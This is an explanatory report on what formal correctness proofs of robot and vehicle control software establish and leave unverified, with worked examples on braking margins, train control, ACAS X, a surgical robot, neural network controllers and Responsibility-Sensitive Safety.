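# What a correctness proof of robot control code leaves unverified

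## What does it mean to prove a robot's control program correct?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program, or a model of a machine, meets its *specification*, a precise written statement of what it must do. People write such proofs with a *theorem prover*, a program that checks each step against the rules of a logic. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes such proofs for railway systems, aircraft collision avoidance and ground robots. A proof is attractive for a robot that shares a floor with people because it covers every case within the specification, including those nobody thought to test.

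A correctness proof of a control program can show that a robot never hits a wall only by assuming facts about the robot's brakes, sensors and clocks. The program handles only numbers, so reasoning about it cannot establish how those physical parts behave.

### The control loop

Nearly every robot repeats the same cycle. Its sensors measure quantities such as its own speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle. A program called the *controller* reads those measurements and picks a command, such as accelerate, brake or steer. An *actuator*, such as a motor or a brake, carries out the command, and the robot then moves according to the laws of physics until the controller's next decision. Control engineers call the physical part of the system the *plant*, and a proof models it with differential equations.

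The control period, T, is the longest time allowed between two decisions. With T = 0.05 s, the robot makes at least twenty decisions a second. At 1 m/s, it travels up to 5 cm between decisions, and the last command stays in force over that distance. Most of the arithmetic below follows from this.

### Testing, simulation and proof

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) compares three ways a developer can check whether the loop keeps the robot from hitting the furniture. A test puts a real robot in a real room, so the physics is right, but each run covers only one scenario with one set of parameters. Simulation makes runs easier but less realistic, because a model supplies the sensor values and the motion. Both methods can find bugs, but neither can show that no bugs remain, because they cover only finitely many runs.

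A proof also works on a model, but it can cover infinitely many runs of that model. Where a test fixes a top speed of, say, 2 m/s, a proof can leave the top speed as a symbol and settle all values at once. A proof also requires a more precise statement of the requirements. A test plan can ask that the robot "not collide" without saying whether a slow bump counts, but a formula has to specify this. Physical tests cover only a few runs, but they use the real floor, whereas a proof, like a simulation, gives no information about whether its model is realistic.

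### Two things one can prove

The more familiar kind of proof concerns code. The best example in robotics is *Guaranteeing Functional Safety* (Täubig, Frese and colleagues, 2012), which presents a collision-avoidance component for automated guided vehicles, the driverless carts used in factories and warehouses. Its C program takes the vehicle's speed and turning rate, each as an interval wide enough to cover measurement error, and computes a *safety zone*, a region of floor that contains everything the vehicle could sweep over while braking to a stop. A laser scanner then monitors the zone, and the vehicle stops if anything is inside it.

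The team wrote a specification directly above each C function, in the language of the theorem prover Isabelle. The specification for the central function essentially requires it to compute a zone that contains the arc traced by every point of the robot's body, for every braking distance and turning angle in the given intervals. The team then proved that the C code meets its specifications. TÜV Süd, a German certification body, accepted the proof as the main evidence for conformance with the third of four safety levels in the industrial standard IEC 61508, one level above what such vehicles usually need.

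This is a strong result, and Täubig and colleagues are unusually frank about its limits, listing eight assumptions. The formula for how far the vehicle travels while braking came from a pen-and-paper derivation, which assumes that the vehicle keeps its steering angle while it brakes and that its brakes dissipate energy within certain bounds. Isabelle checked that the code computes this formula, but not that the vehicle's actual braking matches it. The proof also treats the computer's numbers as ideal integers and reals, so the team tested separately for overflow and rounding error, then enlarged the zone by 0.1% of its largest coordinate (a millimetre per metre) to allow for rounding. The certificate did not cover integration into a vehicle, so whoever does that is responsible for the compiler, the processor, the correctness of the input intervals and the reaction to the output.

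The Isabelle proof relates the inputs of a C function to its outputs. It involves a good deal of geometry but does not model motion over time.

Mitsch and colleagues prove a statement of the other kind. They put the controller and the differential equations of the robot's motion into a single formula and prove that the two together never bring the robot into contact with an obstacle. This proof covers the motion but not the code that the robot runs. Their controller is an abstract program that deliberately leaves many choices open, and nobody loads it onto a robot as it stands. Someone who reads that "the collision avoidance was formally verified" therefore has to ask which kind of proof was done, since each leaves out roughly what the other covers.

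### Facts about the world, specification, requirement

Software engineers ran into the same difficulty long before anyone verified robots. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997) describes it by separating three kinds of statement. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary based on the paper, defines them by grammatical mood. A *requirement* expresses a wish about the world. *Domain knowledge* describes how the world is, with or without the machine. A *specification* also expresses a wish, but one that a programmer can implement directly. Zave later put the paper's message more bluntly, saying that the environment is "the only thing" when it comes to requirements.

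Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation between the three as

E, S ⊢ R

where E stands for the facts about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The sign ⊢ means that R follows from E and S by logic alone, with no further knowledge of the world. If you need one more fact to get to R, that fact belonged in E.

Jackson's example is a lift, with the requirement that the car comes to the floor where somebody pressed the button. The computer can only set the motor's direction, switch the motor on and off, and read a sensor at each floor. Three facts about the equipment connect these actions to the requirement: with the motor on and set upwards, the car starts to rise; the sensor at a floor turns on once the car is within 8.25 inches below it; and a rising car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. The specification follows from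 these facts. The computer must set the motor upwards, switch it on, wait for the floor's sensor to turn on, and then switch the motor off. The car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough to meet the requirement.

If the brake wears until the car coasts 12 inches, the car stops almost 4 inches above the floor and people trip on the way out. The program has not changed and still meets S, so a proof that it meets S is still valid, but E no longer holds. Jackson distinguishes such accidents, where the software satisfies its specification but the outcome is bad anyway, from ordinary programming errors, which need a different solution.

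For a robot approaching a wall, R is the condition that it never touches the wall. S is a rule about signals, such as "whenever the measured distance is below this threshold, command full braking". E contains everything the rule depends on: the brakes work, the distance reading is correct, and the controller runs on time. A proof about code, like the one in Isabelle, shows that a program satisfies S. A proof about controller and plant together establishes the ⊢, and attempting it would reveal a wrong threshold. Neither proof shows that E is true.

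### Reading the formula

Proving a moving robot's control program correct requires a language that can express both program steps and motion. Systems that combine the two are called *hybrid systems*. This report uses the notation of *hybrid programs*, which are small programs in which a differential equation can appear as a statement.

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | set x to the value of e |
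| `x := *` | set x to any real number whatever |
| `?Q` | carry on if Q is true, otherwise discard this run |
| `α; β` | run α, then β |
| `α ∪ β` | run either α or β |
| `α*` | repeat α any number of times, including none |
| `x′ = f(x) & Q` | let x change along the equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |

*Differential dynamic logic*, or dL, is the logic for making claims about such programs. Its main device is a pair of square brackets: [α]P is true if P holds after every run of α. KeYmaera X is the theorem prover for this logic. Most of the safety results obtained with it have one shape:

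`init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe`

The formula means that if *init* is true at the start, then *safe* is true after the controller makes a decision and the robot moves under it, however many times this repeats. *safe* must also hold during each movement, because the differential equation may stop at any instant and a run can therefore end partway through.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) gives about the simplest robot that fits the pattern. It drives down a corridor towards an obstacle at distance d. The plant is the equation d′ = −v, where v is the robot's speed, together with a clock that forces a new decision after at most T seconds. The controller may always set v to zero, and it may choose any speed up to the robot's maximum if d is at least that maximum times T. *Safe* means d ≥ 0. The proof is short because the robot can cover at most its maximum speed times T between decisions,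 and the controller lets it move only if d is at least that large.

With a maximum speed of 1 m/s and T = 0.05 s, the robot may keep driving until it is 5 cm from the obstacle. This distance is so small because the model assumes that the robot stops instantly. Bohrer and colleagues deliberately chose this simplification for a real robot that drives slowly relative to how hard it can brake, where it does little harm. The proof would still go through for a heavier robot, but that robot would hit the obstacle because it needs more room to stop. Platzer makes the same point with a verified model of a bouncing ball, `bouncing-ball.kyx`. If someone renames the file `car.kyx`, the prover still accepts it, but the proof doesn't show that any car is safe.

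### A robot, a wall and 0.60 metres

Suppose a robot with real brakes drives straight at a fixed obstacle with speed s. It can accelerate at up to A and brake at b. The controller in Mitsch and colleagues' first model has three options. It can always brake, it can stay put if the robot is already standing still, and it can accelerate at A only if the obstacle is far enough away.

Suppose that the controller chooses to accelerate. In the worst case the next decision comes a full T seconds later. By then the robot has covered

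sT + AT²/2

and its speed has risen to s + AT. If it now brakes, stopping takes a further (s + AT)²/2b. Multiplied out, that is

s²/2b + (A/b)(AT²/2 + sT).

The first term is the braking distance from the original speed, and the second is the extra braking that the newly gained speed costs. Adding the ground covered before braking began gives the condition for accelerating:

distance > s²/2b + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Ts)

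For a robot moving at 1 m/s, with A = b = 1 m/s² and T = 0.05 s, the braking distance from the present speed is 0.50 m. The bracket (AT²/2 + Ts) is 0.05125 m, and the factor of 2 in front of it makes the added distance 0.1025 m. The total is 0.6025 m, or about 0.60 m. Adding the two stages of motion gives the same total, since the robot travels 5.1 cm while speeding up to 1.05 m/s and then 55.1 cm while braking to a stop.

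The 10 cm added to the braking distance account for T, and leaving them out is a natural mistake. The dynamic window algorithm, a widely used obstacle avoidance method from 1997 on which Mitsch and colleagues based their controller, defines its admissible speeds by braking distance alone and neglects reaction time. Suppose a controller accelerates whenever the obstacle is more than 0.50 m away, and the robot is at 0.55 m. After one period it is moving at 1.05 m/s with just under 0.50 m left. It needs 0.55 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.32 m/s with its brakes fully on. A tester could easily miss this collision, since it happens only if the controller makes a decision while the robot is within a particular 10 cm of floor, but an attempt to prove the controller safe would fail every time because of it.

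### Why one cycle is enough

The derivation covers a single decision, but the formula covers any number of them, and infinitely many rounds can't be checked one by one. The proof therefore uses induction with a *loop invariant*, a condition J that is true at the start, that each round of the loop preserves, and that implies *safe*. Proving these three properties establishes the formula for every number of rounds.

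The obvious candidate for J is the safety property itself, distance > 0. It fails. A robot 1 cm from the wall and moving at 1 m/s satisfies it, and no command can keep it satisfied. J has to rule out states from which a crash is already unavoidable. The invariant that Mitsch and colleagues use is

distance > s²/2b

that is, the robot always has room to stop from its present speed.

The invariant is that the robot's distance to the obstacle exceeds its braking distance, s²/2b. It is true at the start, because the robot begins at rest, some distance from the obstacle. It implies safety, because s²/2b is never negative. The proof must then show, for each of the controller's options, that one round preserves the invariant. If the robot stands still, nothing changes. If it brakes for t seconds, it travels st − bt²/2 and its braking distance shrinks by the same amount, so the remaining distance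 is still larger. If it accelerates, the controller has already checked that there will be enough room to brake after a full period, and if the next decision comes early, the robot is slower and farther from the obstacle than it would be then.

The theorem that Mitsch and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X is more general than the straight-line version. Their robot drives along circular arcs and can choose a new arc at each decision. The model doesn't include perfectly straight driving, but uses arcs of very large radius instead. To keep the arithmetic manageable, they replace the circle that the robot could reach with the square around it. An obstacle on the diagonal then has to be up to √2 times as far away as with the circle, about 0.85 m in the example, before the robot may accelerate. The result holds for every A ≥ 0, b > 0 and T > 0, so nobody has to redo the proof for a robot with weaker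 brakes, though someone still has to determine the value of b for that robot.

### What the example assumes

Given its assumptions, the 0.60 m is beyond dispute. These are the assumptions, starting from the property itself and working down to the machinery:

1. A positive distance from a stationary obstacle is what people want from the robot. The obstacle never moves (one that approaches needs a larger margin), and reaching a destination is no part of the property. A robot that never leaves its starting place satisfies the formula perfectly.
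2. The hybrid program contains all the runs that matter. The square brackets cover only runs that the program allows, and every test and every limit such as "at most T seconds" removes some. A badly written one can remove the crashes. The real robot must also start in a state that satisfies *init*.
3. The robot moves as the equations describe. On a command to brake it slows by at least b, on whatever surface it happens to be. It never gains speed faster than A, it never rolls backwards, and it follows the arc that the controller chose. The model treats the robot as a point, so somebody has enlarged the obstacles to make up for its body.
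4. The speed and distance that the controller reads are the true ones, and the nearest obstacle shows up in the sensor data at all.
5. A new decision takes effect within T seconds, counting the delays in the sensors, the computation and the actuators.
6. The program on the robot makes only choices that *ctrl* allows, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. The compiler and the processor carry it out faithfully, and finite machine numbers do the work of the real numbers in the proof without tipping a comparison the wrong way.
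7. The prover is sound. For KeYmaera X that means a core of under 2,000 lines of code, plus the outside software, Mathematica or Z3, to which it hands the final arithmetic.

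## What has been proved about robots and vehicles with KeYmaera X?

The proof about the robot and its wall is a small example of a method that researchers have also applied to trains, cars, aircraft and a surgical robot. Platzer and his co-authors produced most of these proofs. KeYmaera X dates from 2015, and the earlier proofs used its predecessors, KeYmaera and KeYmaeraD, which work with the same logic or an extension of it. People call all of these systems "verified", but the proofs establish rather different things.

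### Trains and cars

Under the European Train Control System, a signalling standard, a train receives permission by radio to travel up to a certain point on the track. It must stop before that point unless a new permission arrives, which is the wall problem on a larger scale. In a 2013 talk, Platzer and Quesel gave 300 km/h as the target speed. A train braking from that speed at 0.5 m/s² needs 6.9 km to stop.

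Platzer and Quesel (2009), in *European Train Control System*, proved that trains following the protocol don't collide and can make progress. They also proved that the conditions on the protocol's parameters are *sharp*, meaning necessary as well as sufficient, so if the conditions are loosened, a crash is possible in the model. The 0.60 m rule for the robot came with no such proof. The parameters in *European Train Control System* also have to leave room for wind, friction and inaccuracies in the model. The trains remain safe when an ordinary industrial speed regulator replaces an idealised one. These results apply to a model of the protocol, not to the software on a particular train.

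Braking is harder to model for freight trains because air brakes take hold gradually, as the pressure change travels along the train, and gravity works against them on a descent. Symbolaris' *Case Study*, the research group's online list of its train proofs, includes a 2017 proof for trains with air pressure brakes. Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer followed in 2022 with controllers for the US Federal Railroad Administration's motion model, in which forces from the track act against the brakes. A sum of forces replaces the single constant b of the robot example, so using the model requires knowledge of the track as well as the train.

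In 2011, Loos, Platzer and Nistor proved that cars under adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead, never collide, however many share the road. The cars in the model move in straight lines along their lanes. The proof also has to restrict the other drivers, because a car can follow at less than its full braking distance only if the car in front cannot stop faster than some known limit. Mitsch and colleagues cite this work as an example of ensuring safety through strict constraints on everyone else, and chose weaker constraints for their own robots.

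### A surgical robot with a gap in its fence

Surgery at the base of the skull takes place close to the eye sockets, the ear canals, and major arteries and nerves. A research robot for such operations holds the surgical tool together with the surgeon. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out a permitted volume with flat planes called *virtual fixtures*. The robot senses the force of the surgeon's hand and converts it into a tool velocity. The tool moves freely well inside the volume, moves sluggishly within a distance D of a plane, and should stop at the plane.

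Engineers had already tried the robot on a cadaver. Its first control law kept the tool inside the planes but slowed it in every direction near a plane, even when the surgeon was pulling away. A revised law reduced only the part of the velocity directed at the plane, by more as the tool got closer, and handled the planes one after another. The designers knew the calculation behaved irregularly where planes met at acute angles, but they weren't sure what practical effect this had.

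In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013) set out to prove that a tool starting inside the planes stays inside them. Their first proof succeeded but could easily have misled them, because it covered only a single plane and a controller that reacts continuously, with no delay. They ran into trouble when they tried to allow any number of planes, because a controller has to loop over the list of planes and the logic doesn't permit a loop inside a differential equation. Such a loop would have to finish again at every instant, which no computer could do.

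So the team modelled the controller as a program that decides at least once every 18.2 ms. With this delay, a tool can cross the whole sluggish zone between two decisions. For example, a tool moving at 11 cm/s could cross a zone 2 mm deep. The team redesigned the controller to predict the tool's path over the coming period, and used KeYmaera to prove the new version safe for one plane.

The proof failed with two planes, and the reason can be reconstructed with an example. Suppose a floor and a sloping ceiling meet at 30°, and the tool is almost in the corner between them. The surgeon pushes it down at 1 cm/s and towards the corner at 1 cm/s. The correction for the floor removes the downward part, which leaves 1 cm/s straight towards the corner. The tool is now heading into the ceiling, although the surgeon's push was not. The correction for the ceiling then removes the part that points into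 the ceiling. The remaining motion is parallel to the ceiling and so slopes downwards, which takes the tool through the floor at about 0.43 cm/s. Reversing the order doesn't help, because the surgeon's push needs no correction for the ceiling, and the floor's correction then sends the tool into the ceiling.

Kouskoulas and colleagues found the general form of this counterexample while working on one case of the proof in KeYmaera. The counterexample applies to any algorithm that corrects for planes in sequence by subtraction, so changing the parameters would not have fixed the design.

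Their new algorithm multiplies the whole velocity by a factor k between 0 and 1. During one control period, the tool's distance from a plane is

d₀ + k·m(t)

where d₀ is the distance at the start and m(t) is the change in distance that the surgeon's hand would cause without damping. If this sum stays non-negative for one value of k, it stays non-negative for every smaller value, because d₀ is itself non-negative. The algorithm can therefore go through the planes in any order and keep the smallest k it finds. A later plane can slow the tool further but cannot push it back across an earlier one.

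The proof in KeYmaeraD covers any finite number of planes at any angles in three dimensions. It splits into 140 main cases, which are the combinations of ten cases for the resistance the surgeon feels, seven for the shape of the tool's path, and two for which kind of damping prevails. It has 156,024 steps, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check them.

Some of its assumptions matter in surgery. The model lets the force of the hand change at any rate, but it keeps that rate constant within each period and gives it to the controller before the controller acts. A real controller would have to estimate the rate from past readings. The model also treats the measured position as exact and the gain between force and speed as constant, although the gain is non-linear in the actual robot. The surgeon places the planes, so the theorem can't ensure that an artery lies on the far side of them.

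Kouskoulas and colleagues do not describe any trial of the new algorithm on the robot, but the trade magazine Medical Design Briefs reported that the researchers had verified the new controller as "safe and reliable". The theorem establishes only one safety property, not reliability.

### ACAS X: checking a table against a theorem

Earlier aircraft proofs, such as Platzer and Clarke's 2009 proof of a roundabout manoeuvre, covered manoeuvres that researchers had designed with proof in mind. ACAS X, by contrast, is an industrial product. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it for airliners as the successor to TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large passenger aircraft must carry. When another aircraft (the *intruder*) comes near, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, descend or keep vertical speed within a limit. It is meant to prevent *near mid-air collisions*, in which two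 aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

ACAS X uses large tables of scores rather than a short rule like the robot's 0.60 m threshold. An optimisation procedure computed the scores for each possible advisory, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of interrupting pilots. In flight, the system interpolates between the entries and picks the advisory with the best score. The version called run 13 has 648,591,384,375 combinations of positions, speeds and previous advice, far too many to put into a hybrid program.

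Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, therefore left the tables out of the proof. For each advisory, they worked out a *safe region*, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who obeys will avoid the intruder. They proved in KeYmaera that a system that gives advisories only within these regions never allows a near collision. They then compared the regions with the tables.

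When the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the worst case the model allows is that the pilot accelerates downwards during the reaction delay, then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, and finally settles at exactly 1,500 feet per minute. Every other pilot who follows the advisory flies on or above this path, so an intruder that stays more than 100 feet below it is safe. Stated directly, this condition refers to every future moment, which suits a proof but is slow to evaluate billions of times. The team therefore derived a second, quantifier-free formula by tracing the corners of the 500-by-100-foot zone along the path, and proved the two equivalent.

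In a first comparison, on the older run 12, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues examined 4,461,600 head-on encounters. The advice failed the test in 44,306 of them. In 11,524 of these, the intruder was already too close for any advisory to help, and in the other 32,782 a different advisory would have passed. The run 13 comparison covered all 648.6 billion combinations. With a pilot who takes three seconds to respond, the advice failed where another advisory would have passed in 15.2 billion of them, or 2.3%. The remaining 97.7% includes encounters in which no advisory could have helped, so it doesn't measure how often the advice was safe.

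One counterexample can be checked by hand. The intruder is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, and the aircraft approach each other horizontally at 180 feet per second. Our aircraft climbs at 50 feet per second and the intruder descends at the same rate. They will draw level horizontally after about 22 seconds. Without any advice, each will have moved 1,111 feet vertically by then, and our aircraft will be over 1,000 feet above the intruder. But ACAS X advises "do not climb". If our aircraft levels off with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, it gains only another 155 feet, while the intruder still descends 1,111. The two pass 67 feet apart vertically, so the advice has caused what counts as a near collision. Inspection of the table suggested that inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing were a major cause, and the developers began to correct them.

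The developers regarded many other counterexamples as false alarms. ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later if necessary, but in the first version of the test the pilot followed the initial advice forever. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) introduced a more forgiving test. An advisory is *safeable* if it is safe or if later advice can still make it so. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration. In these remaining states, the first piece of advice may lead to a situation that no later advice can make safe, although a safe alternative exists. Some advice that fails the test is harmless because the regions, unlike the train conditions, are sufficient but not necessary for safety.

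It is unclear how much of this required a proof, since the developers' own simulations had independently exposed one of the published counterexamples. But the theorem reduces all the permitted futures of an encounter to one arithmetic condition on its present state, which made it possible to check every table entry. The check still took about eight days on ten computers with 48 cores each.

The assumptions are severe. A single intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed and never reacts. Our aircraft doesn't turn, its pilot obeys within the stated delay, and ACAS X has exact data on every position and speed. The comparison also leaves out the adjustments that the full system makes in flight, for instance near the ground. It covers only the table entries, and between them interpolation can select an advisory that wasn't the best choice at any of the surrounding entries. Jeannin and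 colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) argue in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that the restrictions on the intruder limit how useful the earlier guarantees are in real encounters. They instead treat the encounter as a game between the two aircraft.

### What a more realistic model costs

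Mitsch and colleagues proved a series of properties of ground robots in KeYmaera X, and comparing the proofs gives some idea of how much longer they get as the models become more realistic. The proof for fixed obstacles takes 30,355 steps, which KeYmaera X checks in 89 seconds. The proof for a robot with a limited field of view, one of several safety properties in the series, takes 173,989 steps and 1,006 seconds, which is nearly six times as many steps and eleven times as long.

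These times measure how long a computer needs to check a finished proof. They exclude the months people spend looking for the right invariant, and times from one prover are a poor guide to times in another. In the ACAS X work, most of the proof effort went into simplifying arithmetic by hand, because the general procedure for eliminating quantifiers is too slow for formulas with 18 variables.

Simplifications that keep the arithmetic manageable can make a robot stay farther from obstacles than safety requires. Mitsch and colleagues describe a robot that drives in a circle with a radius of 0.32 m at a constant 4 m/s, with T = 1 s. It goes round twice before its next decision and never gets more than 0.64 m from its starting point, but the usual condition, which ignores the shape of the path, still requires 4 m of clearance. Mitsch and colleagues added an alternative condition based on the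 obstacle's distance from the circle, and proved the controller safe again with a longer invariant.

### From rules to neural networks

A neural network contains no readable rule and is too large to place inside a hybrid program. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer divide the work much as the ACAS X team did. They start from a *control envelope*, which describes all the decisions that a dL proof has shown to be safe, and turn it into a specification for the network alone.

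Suppose a network reads the robot's speed and its distance from the wall, and outputs either "accelerate" or "brake". The existing proof covers any controller that accelerates only beyond the threshold distance. We therefore need to check whether any input makes the network output "accelerate" at or below the threshold, which is 0.60 m at 1 m/s. This check doesn't require modeling the robot's motion over time. A neural network verifier, a tool that analyzes all inputs in a range at once, may be able to do it. If no such input exists, the collision theorem applies to the network for runs of any length.

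The threshold contains the square of the speed, but most neural network verifiers accept only linear conditions. So Teuber and colleagues built a second method, Mosaic, that lets these verifiers handle polynomial conditions too.

They tried the approach on a standard benchmark in which neural networks give vertical collision avoidance advice to aircraft. They proved the networks safe for unlimited time in some scenarios, and in the others they listed every region where the advice is unsafe. In one respect this is stronger than the comparison with the ACAS X tables, because it covers whole regions of inputs rather than sample points. It still depends on every assumption about motion and sensing built into the envelope.

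A year later, *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) studied a highway car with a neural network controller. The model has a single lane with cars ahead or behind, and the proof of its driving rules excludes collisions on trips of any length, even if reaction time and brake force vary along the way. In trying to connect these rules to a trained controller, Prebet and colleagues found that the case study's written specification disagreed with its simulator, highway-env. They tried to reconcile the two and then found numerous counterexamples, which they take as a sign of problems in the environment provided for training the network.

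### What "verified" meant

| System | Main result | Important assumptions | What "verified" referred to |
|---|---|---|---|
| European trains, 2009 | No collisions; sharp conditions on parameters | Bounded disturbances, known braking | Property of a protocol model |
| Adaptive cruise control, 2011 | No collisions among any number of cars | Straight lanes, limits on other cars | Property of a model |
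| Surgical robot, 2013 | Old design unsafe; new one stays inside the planes | Exact position, predictable force within each period | Flaw in a design, then property of a model of its replacement |
| ACAS X, 2015–2016 | Safe regions; billions of table entries outside them | Straight flight, perfect sensing, obedient pilot | Property of a model, then a test of the product's tables |
| Ground robots, 2017 | Several kinds of collision avoidance | Bounds on motion and reaction time | Property of a family of controllers |
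| Freight trains, 2022 | Safe stopping under US federal motion model | Known track and brake forces | Property of a model |
| Neural controllers, 2024–2025 | Some networks safe, others with counterexamples | Same as the envelope's | Property of a model, plus a check of a trained network |

The ACAS X comparison came closest to a check on deployed software, because it used the actual tables of a system under development. The neural network checks also examined the component that makes the decisions, though in benchmarks and not in a vehicle. None of the theorems in the table covers a complete program running on a machine. The corridor robot of Bohrer and colleagues is unusual because its proof did reach the hardware.

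## Does the proved property amount to safety?

Even a proof that reaches the hardware, such as the one for the corridor robot, establishes only the condition that somebody wrote after the square brackets. That condition may be called *safe* and still be weaker than what a person on the same floor would mean by the word. Mitsch and colleagues proved four conditions for ground robots, each with "safety" in its name, and each allows some collisions.

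### Four kinds of "safe"

*Static safety*, the property from the wall example, means that the robot keeps a positive distance from every stationary obstacle. The proof assumes that obstacles never move, so the robot can run over someone who steps in front of it without contradicting the theorem.

*Passive safety* deals with moving obstacles. No robot can prevent every collision with those, since anyone can walk up to a parked robot and kick it. The property therefore requires a positive distance only while the robot itself is moving:

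s ≠ 0 → distance > 0

Suppose the robot stops just past a blind corner, and somebody pushing a loaded trolley comes round the corner too fast to stop. The trolley hits the robot, but the proved property still holds because the robot's speed was zero.

*Passive friendly safety* is meant for that corner. While it moves, the robot must also leave other people enough room to stop, which is

V²/2bₒ + τV

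where V is the top speed of moving obstacles, bₒ their braking deceleration and τ their reaction time. The theorem adds that an obstacle with this much room can stop without touching the robot. To express "can", dL has a second pair of brackets: ⟨α⟩P is true if P holds after at least one run of α. Mitsch and colleagues needed a more realistic obstacle here, because the obstacles in the passive safety model can stop instantly, which makes avoiding a collision trivial. They also fixed its direction, so that the robot never depends on other people swerving. But "at least one run" means only that the person with the trolley is able to stop. If they are looking at their phone, the trolley still hits the robot, and the theorem counts this as their fault.

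*Passive orientation safety* is for robots that cannot see in every direction. Under plain passive safety, a robot may have to stop because someone is close behind it, even when driving on would increase the distance. The orientation version makes the robot responsible only for what lay in its field of view when it chose its current path, and requires it to be able to stop before leaving the area it could see at that point. Unlike plain passive safety, it allows collisions while the robot is moving. Mitsch and colleagues point out that two robots driving side by side, each with a narrow view to the front, might collide when their paths cross, even though both could have the same valid proof.

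### From 0.60 to 2.70 metres

The robot driving at 1 m/s needed 0.60 m of clear floor before it could accelerate towards a fixed wall. With moving obstacles, the worst case is somebody who walks straight at the robot until it has stopped. Stopping takes up to T + (s + AT)/b, or 1.10 s in the example, and at V = 1 m/s that person covers 1.10 m. Passive safety therefore needs 1.70 m. In full, the condition is

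distance > s²/2b + Vs/b + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + T(s + V))

For passive friendly safety, the robot must also allow for the other party's stopping distance. If others brake at 1 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.5 s, this adds 0.5 m for reacting and 0.5 m for braking, for a total of 2.70 m.

Larger margins make robots slower. In a doorway that leaves 0.25 m of clearance, the robot can drive at 0.61 m/s if everything around it stands still, but only at 0.12 m/s if things may move at 1 m/s.

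The article gives 0.61 m instead of 1.70 m. An appendix lists minimum distances for five robots among moving obstacles, but all five are the same as the distances for fixed obstacles. In a neighbouring list of ten top speeds, seven fit the right formula and two appear to be swapped. The remaining value is 1 m/s for a robot driving through a doorway, where the formula doesn't allow it to move at all.

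If a robot relied on the table's 0.61 m and accelerated towards someone approaching at 1 m/s, it would still be moving at about 0.78 m/s when they met. This does not affect the theorem, because KeYmaera X checked a symbolic formula and the proof did not use the table. However, a busy engineer would copy the numbers from the table.

### A speed limit for strangers

The obstacle model behind the 1.70 m restricts little besides the obstacles' speed, which can't exceed V. Obstacles may head in any direction and turn instantly, and in one version of the proof they may change course any number of times between two of the robot's decisions.

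The robot's builder can measure b and T, which are properties of the robot, but V is an assumption about people whom the builder has never met and cannot instruct. Suppose the robot has just started to accelerate with 1.70 m of room, and a person is walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. They collide 0.77 s later, with the robot still moving at 0.33 m/s.

The obvious remedy is a larger V, but each extra metre per second adds 1.10 m to the required clearance. Mitsch and colleagues suggest two ways to limit this. The first gives each obstacle its own V, so that the robot stays farther from a cyclist than from a pram, but the robot must then tell them apart. The second sets V from measurements, for instance at two standard deviations above the average speed, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. If speeds follow a bell curve, about one person in 44 moves faster than that V.

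### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Cars couldn't share a motorway if every driver had to allow for anything the surrounding cars could physically do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who work for Mobileye, a developer of driver assistance and self-driving systems, start from this problem in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it. They note that a car with traffic on all sides has no such action, and that avoiding these situations would mean "staying in the parking lot".

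The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model is designed so that a car never *causes* an accident. It turns tort law's duty of care, the duty to take reasonable care not to harm others, into five rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must treat right of way as something given, not taken, and be careful where visibility is limited. It must also avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

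For the first rule, the safe distance to the car in front is

(own worst-case stopping distance) − v²/2b_max

where v is the front car's speed and b_max the hardest braking that the rear car assumes of it. The first part is the formula behind the 0.60 m. If our robot follows another at 1 m/s and assumes that it never brakes harder than 2 m/s², it can subtract 0.25 m and needs only 0.35 m. Passive safety required 1.70 m because it allowed for the robot in front turning round and charging.

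The shorter distance is safe only if the assumption holds. If the robot in front hits a pillar and stops dead, 0.35 m is not enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max, and that the car behind cannot know what the front car's brakes can do. A larger b_max covers more cases but makes driving more timid, and an infinite one treats every car ahead as a fixed obstacle. They conclude that regulators should set the values. They also prove that no collisions occur if all cars on a multi-lane road follow the rules.

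RSS is stricter than passive safety in one way. When another driver misbehaves, a car that follows RSS must take evasive action if it can do so without endangering anyone else, whereas a passively safe robot only has to stop.

The arithmetic has held up fairly well. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved in KeYmaera X that the rules for keeping distance along a lane prevent collisions and are optimal. But Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a case where the original formula fails. The 2017 proof includes a passing remark that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, but the statement of the formula omits this condition. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the front one brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear one brakes at 8 m/s² half a second later. The formula gives a safe distance of zero because the rear car needs much less room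 to stop. But the front car drops back by half a metre in that half second, so the cars collide. They need a gap of 1 m, which the corrected formula gives.

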